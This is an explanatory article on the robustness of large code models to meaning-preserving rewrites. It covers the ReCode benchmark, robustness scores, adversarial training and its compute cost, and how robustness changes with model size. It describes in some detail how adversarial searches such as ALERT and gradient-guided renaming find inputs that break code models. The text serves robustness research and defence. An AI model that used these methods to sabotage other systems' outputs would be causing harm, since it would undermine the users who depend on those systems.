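# How well large code models withstand meaning-preserving rewrites, with and without robust training

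## Rewrites, code generators and how robustness is scored

Large language models trained on source code finish half-written functions, write new ones from an English description and repair faulty ones. Programmers can express the same computation in many ways, so these models receive different text for the same task. Researchers call a code model robust if its output stays correct when someone rewrites the program text in the prompt without changing what the program does. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, repeats the common observation that one extra space or a slightly different function name sometimes leads to a completely different completion.

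Much of the early research studied small models that read a program and predict one thing about it, such as a fitting name for a method. Researchers developed adversarial training and certification on those models. Adversarial training trains on the rewrites that hurt the current model most. Certification tries to show, by a proof or a bound with stated confidence, that no rewrite in a defined set breaks the model. Large code models produce whole programs, which changes what robustness means and how to score it.

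### One function, four rewrites

A semantics-preserving rewrite changes a program's text without changing its behaviour. The following Python function counts the numbers in a list that are below a limit.

```python
def count_below(nums, limit):
    """Return how many numbers in nums are smaller than limit."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[i] < limit:
            total += 1
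    return total
```

Variable renaming replaces a name everywhere it occurs. Here `i` becomes `b`:

```python
    total = 0
    for b in range(len(nums)):
        if nums[b] < limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A for-to-while switch writes out the counting that the `for` loop did implicitly:

```python
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums):
        if nums[i] < limit:
            total += 1
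        i += 1
    return total
```

An operand swap turns a comparison round and adjusts the operator to match:

```python
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if limit > nums[i]:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Dead-code insertion adds a block that never runs:

```python
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        if False:
            total += 1
        if nums[i] < limit:
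            total += 1
    return total
```

All five versions return 2 for the list 3, 8, 1 and the limit 5. *ReCode* applies the same four kinds of rewrite automatically. To add dead code, it copies a nearby statement into a loop that runs zero times or under a condition that is always false. It renames a variable to a plausible name suggested by CodeBERT (a code model from 2020), the fixed name `VAR_0`, or a random string of letters and digits.

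The wider term perturbation covers any small change to a prompt, including changes to the natural-language part. Some edits add typos, swap in synonyms or change the tense in the docstring, the description in quotation marks under the function's first line. Others change the function's name, such as from `find_char_long` to `findCharLong`. *ReCode* also includes layout edits involving tabs, blank lines and split lines, which don't change behaviour. A programmer can check that a loop switch preserves behaviour by reasoning about the code, but whether a reworded description still means the same is a matter of judgement. One of *ReCode*'s synonym edits changed "string" to "chain", producing the phrase "equal at least 4 character long in a chain". When Wang and colleagues showed pairs of original and edited prompts to five annotators each, the majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in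 90 per cent of the pairs, so some docstring failures may be due to a flawed prompt rather than the model.

### Encoders, generators and unit tests

An encoder turns a program into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises it. Developers usually fine-tune the encoder (train it further on labelled examples) to output a single label such as "vulnerable" or "safe".

A code generator produces code token by token, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Its training consists of predicting the next token of existing text from the tokens before it. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ the training loss is

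loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

so a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Nothing in this formula refers to what the program does when it runs. The model learns which text tends to follow which, and correct behaviour comes along to the extent that the training text was correct. In use, the generator appends one token, reads the lengthened text and appends the next, either always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) or drawing at random according to the probabilities. A wrong variable name written early on therefore stays in the text that the model reads for everything after it.

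After this training, a generator continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good answers, so that it responds to requests like "write a function that counts the numbers below a limit".

Many programs solve the same problem, so comparing a generator's output with one reference solution is a poor test. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a solution as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, small checks that run the function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Their HumanEval set holds 164 hand-written Python problems; a second common set, MBPP, holds 974. The usual score, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues drew n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones and computed

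pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five attempts of which two pass, pass@1 is 0.4 and pass@2 is 0.7.

A test-based score is only as reliable as the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, which lowered pass@1 by up to 19.3 per cent across the models it evaluated. Scores based on textual similarity are less reliable. In *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for models that repair faulty programs, renaming local variables cut the share of bugs repaired within ten attempts by 50 to 57 per cent, but CodeBLEU, which measures the similarity between two code texts, did not detectably drop. The models named there, CodeT5 and PLBART, date from 2021, but the weakness is in CodeBLEU and does not depend on the models' age.

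### What a generator must keep the same

For a classifier, robustness has a simple meaning: the label before the rewrite and the label after it should agree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeFort*, a study of robust training for code generators, point out that this does not carry over. Suppose the prompt is the first part of `count_below`, cut off after the loop's opening line:

```python
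    total = 0
    for i in range(len(nums)):
```

The original completion begins with `if nums[i] < limit:`. If `i` is renamed to `b` in the prompt, a model that gives the same completion still writes `nums[i]`, and the function crashes because Python finds no variable called `i`. A robust completion uses `b` instead. Zhang and colleagues say that a generator's output has to be coherent with the perturbed prompt, whereas a classifier's has to stay the same.

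They turn the distinction into two conditions. Write p for the prompt, r for the original rest of the function, T for one particular change and Cor(…) for "this function passes all its tests". A perturbation is context-free if, for every change T that it allows,

Cor(T(p) + r)

holds, meaning that the original completion still works after the altered prompt. Replacing a word in the docstring by a synonym is of this kind, and so is putting `if False: total = 0` ahead of the loop. A perturbation is context-sensitive if, for every T,

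Cor(T(p) + T(r)) and not Cor(T(p) + r)

which means that the completion works when it undergoes the same change as the prompt and fails when it does not. Renaming `i` to `b` meets both halves. A generator f is then robust to a perturbation if, for every T,

Cor(T(p) + f(T(p)))

This last condition requires the function to work but doesn't require specific code. Given the renamed prompt, a model may replace the two original lines with `total += nums[b] < limit`, which passes the tests because Python counts a true comparison as 1.

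In practice, the two categories are less clean than in the formulas, because the same kind of rewrite can fall into either one depending on where the prompt ends. Renaming a variable is context-sensitive only if the completion uses that variable. Similarly, when a for loop is rewritten as a while loop and the prompt stops right after `while i < len(nums):`, the original completion lacks `i += 1` and the loop never ends, but if the prompt contains the whole loop, the original completion still works. The distinction still matters for training, because a model trained to give identical output after a renaming would learn to write code that crashes by using variable names that no longer exist.

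*ReCode* needs prompts that contain code to test code rewrites, so Wang and colleagues append the first half of the reference solution to each prompt and perturb that half. This makes the problem easier, so these prompts have a separate, higher baseline. For one model with 6 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues measured baselines of about 36 per cent on the plain prompts and about 53 per cent on those with half the solution.

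### Four scores on ten problems

The nominal pass rate is the share of problems that the model solves on unchanged prompts. For the robust pass rate, the tester makes s randomly perturbed versions of each prompt, and a problem counts as solved only if the model solves all s versions. The robust drop is the fall from the first to the second as a share of the first:

robust drop = (nominal pass rate − robust pass rate) / nominal pass rate

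Wang and colleagues add a score called Robust Relative, the fraction of problems where the model's result changes between the original prompt and at least one perturbed version, whether from solved to missed or from missed to solved. They count improvements because a model that fails on a prompt and succeeds after a trivial edit is also unstable.

Take a made-up set of ten problems, three perturbed versions of each (s = 3) and one greedy attempt per prompt.

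| Problem | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | All versions solved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes | none |
| 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes | none |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | yes | none |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail | pass | no | lost |
| 5 | pass | fail | pass | pass | no | lost |
| 6 | pass | fail | fail | fail | no | lost |
| 7 | fail | pass | pass | pass | yes | gained |
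| 8 | fail | fail | pass | fail | no | gained |
| 9 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no | none |
| 10 | fail | fail | fail | fail | no | none |

The model solves six originals, so the nominal pass rate is 60 per cent. It solves every version of problems 1, 2, 3 and 7, which gives a robust pass rate of 40 per cent and a robust drop of 20/60, or 33 per cent. Three problems go from solved to unsolved and two go the other way, so Robust Relative is 50 per cent. It solves 17 of the thirty perturbed prompts, an average of 57 per cent. That average alone would suggest that the perturbations barely affect the model.

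Under this definition, Problem 7 counts towards the robust pass rate even though the model failed the original. The robust pass rate can therefore exceed the nominal one, making the robust drop negative. Zhang and colleagues report a 2-billion-parameter model with a nominal rate of 32.99 per cent and a robust rate of 34.08 per cent when function names switch between the `find_char_long` and `findCharLong` styles, a robust drop of about minus 3 per cent. That switch has only one possible outcome per name, so drawing it ten times adds no new prompts, and requiring every version to pass is little stricter than requiring one to pass.

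When a model makes several attempts per prompt, the robust pass rate uses the pass@k formula with attempts grouped across the s versions of the prompt. The first attempts on all versions form one group, the second attempts form another, and so on. A group is correct only if every attempt in it passes. The number of correct groups replaces c, the number of correct attempts in the original formula.

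Models can rank differently on nominal and robust pass rates. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models that read either tokens or raw bytes, and tested them on *ReCode* with five variants per problem. The token-based model solved more of the unchanged problems than the byte-based one (32.9 per cent against 26.2), but its robust pass rate, averaged over the four classes of perturbation, was lower (14.9 per cent against 18.7). Layout changes accounted for most of the difference in robust pass rate.

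### How severe the worst case is

Studies usually report one robust pass rate for a whole class of perturbations, counting a problem as solved only if the model passes every draw of every type in the class. Zhang and colleagues test seven types of code rewrite (the three renaming schemes, the loop switch, the operand swap, and dead code in two placements) with ten draws each, so one problem can require 70 passes. If the model passed each prompt with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would pass all 70 with probability 0.95⁷⁰, or about 3 per cent. At 0.99 per prompt, it would still pass all 70 only about half the time.

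Independence is a simplification, and the paper's own measurements show how inaccurate it is. After ordinary fine-tuning, a 6-billion-parameter CodeGen model (a family from 2022) had a robust pass rate of 50.35 per cent under the loop switch, 51.53 per cent under the operand swap and 3.32 per cent under dead-code insertion. If the seven types were independent, multiplying their separate rates would give the rate for the whole class, roughly 0.01 per cent. The measured rate was 2.58 per cent. Failures cluster because the model tends to solve an easy problem under every rewrite, and because some draws produce identical prompts, since renaming to `VAR_0` always has the same result. The class rate is just below the rate for dead-code insertion alone. The model coped fairly well with most types and very badly with that one, but a reader who saw only the class rate would conclude that it could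 hardly cope with any rewrite.

The score also depends on the number of draws, s. Wang and colleagues found that drops grow as s rises from 1 to 10 and then begin to level off, while the amount of testing grows in proportion to s. They used five draws; Zhang and colleagues used ten. In the independent case above, with five draws of each of seven types, a model would have to pass 35 times, and its chance of doing so would be about 17 per cent instead of 3. Robust pass rates from two studies are comparable only if both use the same set of rewrites and the same number of draws.

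### Average, sampled and searched rewrites

The mildest kind of test averages over random rewrites. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) reports a "relative degradation", which is calculated like the robust drop but with ordinary pass@1 on the perturbed prompts in place of the robust pass rate. On the ten made-up problems, the relative degradation is about 6 per cent, while the robust drop is 33 per cent. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) uses the average probability that a random perturbation changes a quality score. Such averages are useful for estimating what a typical user will experience.

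The robust pass rate is stricter because it takes the worst result from a random sample. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) called the same idea "worst-of-k" for image classifiers. The method draws k random changes and keeps the one on which the model does worst. With k = 1, this is a single random change, and as k grows, it approaches an exhaustive search.

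A searched attack goes further and looks for the rewrite that does the most damage. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, define an adversary that picks a sequence q of k rewrites to maximise the model's loss L on a program x with the right answer y:

max L(q(x), y) over all sequences q of length k

Their procedure tries possible sequences of rewrites, leaving the new names blank. It then fills the blanks with names that raise the loss as much as possible, using the gradient of the loss to estimate how each candidate token would change it. Finally, it keeps the version with the highest loss.

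Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran the same rewrites with random names in the blanks, which shows how much the search adds. Their test model read the body of a Java method and predicted its name, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap between the predicted words and the true ones) of 37.8. Adding dead code lowered the score by 4.0 points with random names and 7.7 with searched names. Renaming one local variable lowered it by 0.3 and 2.2 points, and wrapping the method in an error handler by 2.5 and 9.4. With random names alone, the model would have seemed almost immune to renaming. It was a small recurrent network, a design that predates today's large generators, so the sizes of these gaps are weak evidence about current models.

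*ReCode* leaves out attacks that search for rewrites to make a model fail, partly because the search takes a lot of compute and partly because it can produce names that no programmer would choose. A low score therefore means that a model fails even on rewrites that were not chosen to make it fail. A determined attacker might still find rewrites that defeat a model with a high score. Even a search that finds none does not prove that none exist, because renaming alone allows unlimited new names and any search tries only some of them.

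## Adversarial training on small code models, and what it would cost on large ones

Adversarial training repeatedly searches for the rewrites on which a model does worst and uses them as training data while the model learns. Most studies of it for code date from 2019 to 2023 and used small models. CodeBERT, one of the largest of these, has about 125 million parameters, while current code generators have billions.

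### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights w that make the loss L small on average over the training examples, each of which is a program x with a right answer y:

min over w of E[ L(w, x, y) ]

Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

min over w of E[ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

Here Qᵏ is the set of all sequences of k rewrites. The inner part searches for the sequence that hurts the current model most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to do better on it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call the opponent in the inner part a k-adversary. With eight kinds of rewrite, a 1-adversary has 8 possible sequences and a 5-adversary has 32,768, not counting the choice of new names. Random augmentation, which trains on randomly perturbed copies, replaces the inner maximum with a random draw and needs no search.

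Suppose that in one training step the model reads the body of `count_below` and has to predict the words "count" and "below". Before training starts, Ramakrishnan and colleagues prepare sketches, which are rewritten versions of the code with blanks for the new names. They can do this in advance because the sketches don't depend on the model's weights. One sketch replaces the name `total` with a blank, and another adds dead code containing a variable whose name is blank.

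The search then fills the blanks. A model represents every word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. If a placeholder with embedding e₀ stands in the blank, and g is the gradient of the loss at that position, then putting in word v changes the loss by roughly

(eᵥ − e₀) · g

The search picks the word with the largest value. One forward and backward pass through the model gives g, which provides an estimate for every word in the vocabulary. Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted this idea from *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019), in which Yefet, Alon and Yahav held a trained model's weights fixed and followed the gradient back to the input to find harmful names.

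Finally, the model runs on the completed versions, and the search compares their actual losses. Suppose the original has a loss of 1.2, the renamed version 1.4, the version wrapped in an error handler 1.9 and the version with dead code 2.1. The training step updates the weights to lower the loss on the dead-code version. When the program comes up again, the model may handle dead code better, and the error-handler version may have the highest loss.

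Ramakrishnan and colleagues took three shortcuts to make this computationally feasible. They reran the search only every one or two epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), chose one worst rewrite for a whole batch of programs instead of one per program, and trained on a weighted mix of the ordinary and adversarial losses, with the weight λ set to 0.4. The second shortcut weakens the adversary, since the worst rewrite for a batch isn't the worst for every program in it.

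Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the training on the same task of predicting method names, in Python as well as Java. Besides the recurrent network, they trained code2seq, which reads paths through the program's syntax tree. They report significant gains in robustness across languages and architectures. Training against a 1-adversary, which applies a single rewrite, also protected against a 5-adversary, which applies up to five in sequence, so training didn't need to include long sequences. This saves a lot of computation, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. But the longer sequences used the same kinds of rewrite as the single ones, so the finding doesn't show that the model would withstand kinds that were missing from training.

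### Hardening CodeBERT with attack examples

A simpler procedure is to attack a fine-tuned model once, add the successful attacks to the training data and fine-tune again. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related encoder that also uses the data flow between variables. Their attack, ALERT, renames local variables and needs only the model's predictions and confidence, not its gradients.

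ALERT uses the encoder itself to suggest replacement names for each variable, generating 60 candidates per occurrence and keeping the 30 closest in meaning to the original. It then ranks the variables by how much hiding each name lowers the model's confidence in the right label. It goes through the variables in that order, trying every candidate for each and keeping the one that lowers the confidence most, until the label changes or no variables are left. If this greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates sets of renamings and keeps those that lower the confidence most. Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked on a scale from 1 to 5. ALERT's names averaged nearly 4, and those from an older attack, MHM, averaged about 2. MHM draws names at random from a large fixed list and then decides whether to accept each change.

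To compare the searches fairly, Yang and colleagues also let MHM draw from ALERT's natural names. Averaged over three tasks, ALERT succeeded on 39 per cent of programs against CodeBERT and 49 per cent against GraphCodeBERT, while MHM with the same names succeeded on 25 and 30 per cent. ALERT's search also took less computation, querying the model about half as often.

The table shows how often ALERT succeeded against the original encoders, and how often the hardened encoders later classified the attack examples correctly.

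| Task | Encoder | ALERT's success rate (%) | Hardened, on ALERT's examples (%) | Hardened, on MHM's examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | CodeBERT | 53.62 | 88.11 | 80.46 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | GraphCodeBERT | 76.95 | 89.04 | 80.81 |
| Detecting duplicate code | CodeBERT | 27.79 | 87.31 | 59.33 |
| Detecting duplicate code | GraphCodeBERT | 7.96 | 91.70 | 48.28 |
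| Identifying the author | CodeBERT | 35.78 | 87.36 | 63.89 |
| Identifying the author | GraphCodeBERT | 61.47 | 96.21 | 98.72 |

Yang and colleagues report that hardening raised accuracy by 87.59 per cent for CodeBERT and 92.32 per cent for GraphCodeBERT. Both gains start from zero, because the test used only examples that had fooled the original encoders. Nobody reran ALERT on the hardened encoders, so the figures measure resistance to old attacks, and a new search might well find names that fool the new weights. The last column gives some reason to suspect this. On duplicate detection, which has only two possible answers, the hardened GraphCodeBERT got fewer than half of MHM's examples right, even though MHM chose from the same names as ALERT. Yang and colleagues also don't report how hardening changed accuracy on unmodified code.

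Min-max training differs in that the search always targets the current weights. This takes more compute because the search must be repeated as the model learns and earlier results become outdated.

### How much the search adds

Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models*, compared five adversarial training methods on two tasks. They examined separately how the method obtains its samples, how it computes the loss, which input data it uses and which model it starts from. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, covers two other methods that are relevant to how much the way of obtaining samples matters.

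CARROT, a method from 2022, periodically adds the results of its own attack to the training set. Averaged over tasks such as detecting duplicate code and predicting defects, it improved robustness by a factor of 5.3, compared with 1.7 for training on MHM's examples. EverI, from 2023, collects all the programs reachable from the original through the permitted rewrites and trains only on the one with the highest loss. According to the review, this protected models better than standard adversarial training did. Both results suggest that a stronger search makes training more effective, although a ratio like 5.3 doesn't measure how robust the models were in absolute terms. The models were recurrent networks, graph networks and encoders such as CodeBERT.

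Adversarial training by itself did much less in *Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020), where models predicted the types of variables and expressions in JavaScript and TypeScript. A prediction counted as robust only if 1,300 rounds of searching found no change that produced a wrong type. Across five architectures, adversarial training raised the robust share by between 0.2 and 7 percentage points, for example from 52.1 to 57.9 per cent for a graph network. Bielik and Vechev attribute the small gains to each prediction depending on the whole program, so that a change anywhere could upset all the predictions. They therefore let the model abstain when unsure and removed the parts of the program that a prediction didn't need. Combined with adversarial training, these additions raised the graph network's robust share to 67.0 per cent and its accuracy on unmodified code from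 86.7 to 87.7 per cent. When the models were allowed to keep abstaining, they answered for about 30 per cent of the samples and were at least 99 per cent robust, counting abstention as a success. Abstaining and removing parts of the input are hard to apply to code generation, because a user expects some code in return and the generated function may depend on any part of the prompt.

### The cost of a search for every training example

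Zhang and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments on code generators because they thought it would take too much computation. Their example was CodeAttack, a 2023 attack that replaces tokens. For an input of n tokens with l possible substitutes each, CodeAttack needs on the order of n forward passes (runs of the model over the input) in the best case and n × l in the worst. Code generators typically read up to 4,096 tokens at once, so Zhang and colleagues estimated that adversarial training would add 4,096 or more forward passes per training example.

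We can compare this with random augmentation by measuring computation in forward passes. A backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step requires the equivalent of about 3 forward passes per example. Random augmentation also requires about 3, since a rewriting program takes almost no time compared with the model. With CodeAttack's best case, the total is 4,096 + 3 = 4,099, or about 1,370 times as much.

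Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their largest model, with 6 billion parameters, on 1.28 million examples (5,000 steps of 256). A forward pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 5 × 10¹³ for a full input of 4,096 tokens. A machine with eight Nvidia A100 processors, running at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. With random augmentation, this machine would finish the whole run in about two days. With a CodeAttack search on every example, it would need about eight years, or about two if the search covered only the quarter that Zhang and colleagues perturbed.

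The compute needed per example grows at least with the square of the input length, because the search needs one pass per token and each pass covers all the tokens. A generator reads from left to right, so changing one token doesn't affect the computation for the tokens before it. Reusing that computation would save about half the work on average, reducing eight years to about four.

### Cheaper searches

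Testing every token wastes compute in a search for semantics-preserving rewrites, because most tokens, such as keywords and brackets, have to stay as they are. A renaming attack only needs to consider the variables. The following estimates compare several ways of choosing the rewrite, again in forward passes per example. They assume eight kinds of rewrite, five variables and 30 candidate names per variable. A search needs gradients for the input but not for the weights, so its backward passes take half the compute.

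| Way of choosing the rewrite | Search | Search and update | Multiple of random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient-guided, one rewrite (k = 1), searched on a model with 350 million parameters | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Three gradient steps on the embeddings | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Gradient-guided, one rewrite (k = 1) | 24 | 27 | 9 |
| ALERT, greedy stage only | 150 | 153 | 51 |
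| ALERT, both stages | 1,750 | 1,753 | 584 |
| CodeAttack, best case | 4,096 | 4,099 | 1,366 |
| Gradient-guided, all sequences of five rewrites (k = 5) | 98,304 | 98,307 | 32,769 |
| CodeAttack, 30 substitutes for every token | 122,880 | 122,883 | 40,961 |

The gradient-guided search takes nine times as long as random augmentation, so the two-day run would take about three weeks on the same machine. That is slow but feasible. Zhang and colleagues' objection is therefore convincing for CodeAttack but not for adversarial training in general. The three-week estimate depends on Ramakrishnan and colleagues' finding that training on single rewrites (k = 1) also protects against longer sequences. If a large generator had to train on all sequences of five rewrites, the gradient-guided search would take longer than CodeAttack's best case.

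Gradient-guided search is harder to apply to modern models. Yang and colleagues point out that the method of Yefet and colleagues is designed for models that treat each name as one unit, whereas CodeBERT splits names into pieces. Large generators split names too. An attack on them must choose several pieces that together form a valid name, and the estimate from a single gradient becomes less accurate when several tokens change at once.

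SPACE, a 2022 method described in *Security of Language Models for Code*, adds a small vector to an identifier's embedding instead of choosing a new name. It uses the same vector wherever the identifier occurs, adjusts it by gradient ascent to raise the loss, and trains the model on the altered embeddings. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT became more accurate with this training and stayed robust against both MHM and ALERT. A few gradient steps take little compute, but the altered embeddings don't correspond to any real name, and the method can't change a program's structure, for example by inserting dead code. Dead code did far more damage than loop switches or operand swaps to the 6-billion-parameter generator that Zhang and colleagues tested, so a defence limited to names would miss the most serious weakness they found.

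Reusing attacks is a third way to save computation. Renewing the search only every one or two epochs works for small models that are trained on the same data many times, but it helps much less with large ones. The 1.28 million examples that Zhang and colleagues used for their 6-billion-parameter model are less than 1 per cent of their training dataset, so a typical example is used at most once, and there is no earlier search to reuse. A small model could instead do the searching for a large one, with a fraction of the computation. The review describes a 2023 attack that creates adversarial programs with small code models and then tries them on large ones such as GPT-4. In training, however, the rewrites that fool the small model may not be the worst ones for the large model, especially once the large model has begun to adapt to them. The procedure would then resemble ALERT's one-off hardening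 more than min-max training.

### What the search should maximise

There is a further obstacle that cheaper computation doesn't remove. Since a generator's completion may have to change along with the prompt, the adversary can't hold the right answer y fixed. With p for the prompt, r for the rest of the function and T for the rewrite, it would have to look for the T that maximises

−log P( T(r) | T(p) )

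which is the loss on the rewritten completion after the rewritten prompt. The adversary can then raise the loss simply by making the completion harder to predict. If it renames `i` to a long random string, every use of that string in the completion adds several improbable tokens to the loss, even if the model would have written a working function with a different structure. Dead code, on the other hand, may barely change the average loss and still cause one wrong token that makes the function fail. The rewrite with the highest loss isn't necessarily one on which the model fails the unit tests.

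An adversary could search for test failures directly, but it would have to generate a complete function and run the tests for each candidate rewrite. Generating 200 tokens takes 200 consecutive model steps, whereas training processes the tokens of an example in parallel. Much of the public code used to train generators also lacks tests. The estimates above are therefore for a search guided by the loss, which may not find the rewrites that make the generated code fail.

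Neither the review nor the work of Zhang and colleagues reports min-max training of a billion-parameter code generator against rewrites. The review lists nine adversarial defences, three of which concern code generation. One trains on descriptions with words replaced or left out, another uses learned vectors to steer the model towards secure code, and the third puts better method names in the prompt. None trains on rewrites found by attacking the current version of the model. The review dates from October 2024, so it doesn't cover the past two years of work.

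## ReCode and its successors: does a larger model withstand rewrites better?

A large code generator may withstand rewrites without any adversarial training, because its training data contains many ways of writing the same computation. Larger models usually solve more problems, so they might also be more robust. Wang and colleagues ran the first broad test of this in December 2022. They compared nine models from 2021 and 2022, none of which had special training against rewrites: six versions of CodeGen (2, 6 and 16 billion parameters), two of InCoder (1 and 6 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion).

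### How ReCode tests a model

Wang and colleagues mention over 30 perturbations but report results for 28: ten for the docstring, six for the function's name, six for the code and six for the layout. For docstring and name edits, the prompt contains only the function's first line and its description. For code and layout edits, it also includes half the reference solution. They sample each random edit five times per problem and apply each deterministic edit once. The models decode greedily, so any change in the output comes from the change in the prompt.

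The docstring edits are fairly mild. The typo generator alters about 5 per cent of the characters, and none of the docstring edits change words that are also names or types in the code. Still, some of the results look odd to programmers. On a scale from 0 to 1, annotators rated the naturalness of the original prompts at 0.92, and that of the perturbed ones at 0.80 on MBPP and 0.75 on HumanEval. Typos and random capitals caused most of the difference. A model that fails on such an edit is usually making a mistake, but sometimes one that users would rarely encounter.

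### More problems solved, more problems lost

Wang and colleagues report that the average robust pass rate of CodeGen-mono, the Python version of CodeGen, rose from 0.174 at 2 billion parameters to 0.217 at 16 billion. Robust Relative, the share of problems whose result changes under some perturbation, also rose, from 27.9 to 35.9 per cent. The larger model therefore looks more robust on the first score but less robust on the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting.

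The table below averages their detailed results over the four classes of perturbation and the two problem sets. These averages differ slightly from the ones they quote (for example, 17.0 per cent instead of 17.4 for the smallest CodeGen-mono), but the direction is the same.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Nominal pass rate (%) | Robust pass rate (%) | Robust drop (%) | Robust Relative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
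| CodeGen-mono | 2 | 35.0 | 17.0 | 50 | 29 |
| CodeGen-mono | 6 | 41.9 | 17.4 | 57 | 36 |
| CodeGen-mono | 16 | 45.8 | 21.7 | 51 | 36 |
| CodeGen-multi | 2 | 22.7 | 8.6 | 62 | 25 |
| CodeGen-multi | 6 | 27.8 | 10.3 | 62 | 28 |
| CodeGen-multi | 16 | 30.1 | 11.9 | 59 | 30 |
| InCoder | 1 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 70 | 19 |
| InCoder | 6 | 24.2 | 8.4 | 64 | 27 |
| GPT-J | 6 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 68 | 21 |

The robust pass rate and the number of changed results can rise together because a model that solves more problems has more correct results that a rewrite can break. With docstring edits on HumanEval, the smallest CodeGen-mono solves 38 of the 164 original problems and 20 problems in every perturbed version. The largest solves 50 and 21, so its robust pass rate is higher by only one problem, while the number of problems with a changed result rises from 34 to 58. The largest model gains more under edits to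 the function's name. It again solves 12 more originals than the smallest, and the number it solves in every version also rises by 12, from 23 to 35. The number of changed results still rises, from 23 to 32.

From the smallest to the largest CodeGen-mono, the nominal pass rate rises by about 11 percentage points on average, and the robust pass rate by about 5. The gap between them widens by 6 points, which accounts for most of the increase in Robust Relative. The robust drop is 50 per cent for the smallest model and 51 for the largest. Overfitting is not needed to explain the wider gap, because both models lose about half of the problems they solve, and the larger one solves more.

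Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this reading. They drew 100 completions per prompt and calculated the scores for different numbers of allowed attempts. With more attempts, Robust Relative rose while the robust drop stayed level. The model was the same throughout, so a higher Robust Relative doesn't necessarily mean that a model is more fragile.

Robustness also doesn't improve steadily with size. The CodeGen-mono model with 6 billion parameters has a larger robust drop than the smaller or the larger model, mostly because of layout edits. On MBPP, adding one empty line at the end of the prompt cut its pass rate from 53.5 to 37.9 per cent, while the other two models each lost between 4 and 5 points. It is hard to see why size would cause this, and there is only one trained model of each size. The HumanEval figures are also imprecise, because a pass rate near 20 per cent on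 164 problems has a standard error of about 3 points.

### The collapse under dead code

*ReCode* reports its largest fall for code rewrites on MBPP, where the pass rate of the largest CodeGen-mono model drops from 0.571 (nominal) to 0.038 (robust). Wang and colleagues take such falls as a sign that the models understand syntax poorly, but their results for each rewrite support a narrower conclusion.

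| Rewrite (MBPP, CodeGen-mono) | 2 billion (%) | 6 billion (%) | 16 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 53.5 | 57.1 |
| Operand swap | 45.0 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Switch between for and while | 43.2 | 49.7 | 53.2 |
| Renaming to a plausible name | 42.8 | 47.5 | 51.1 |
| Renaming to `VAR_0` | 41.7 | 46.1 | 51.3 |
| Renaming to a random string | 35.5 | 40.5 | 42.6 |
| Dead-code insertion | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
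| All six together | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |

Dead code causes nearly all the loss in performance, as it did for the fine-tuned CodeGen model that Zhang and colleagues tested. The largest model solves 12 percentage points more of the problems than the smallest when the prompts are unchanged, but only 1 point more when they contain dead code. On HumanEval, dead code causes a smaller loss, but the robust drop is about 71 per cent at all three sizes.

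One of the failures shows what goes wrong. The task is to write a number in another base, and the prompt stops inside the main loop, just after the inserted dead code:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):
            return ret
```

Without the two inserted lines, the largest CodeGen-mono goes on to extract a digit, divide `x` by the base and return the result. With them, it writes an empty line and stops, so nothing in the loop makes `x` smaller and the function never finishes. The model seems to treat `return ret` as the end of the function, which it often is in ordinary code, even though the line never runs here. Wang and colleagues observe that dead code is especially misleading when the model has to continue directly after it. That may be why performance drops more on MBPP, where many solutions are only a few lines long and leave little room between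 the dead code and the end of the prompt.

Programmers leave disabled code in their files, but they rarely have a loop that runs zero times right where they want a suggestion. The 3.8 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see a failure. It matters more if someone else can put text into the file the model reads.

### Training data against size

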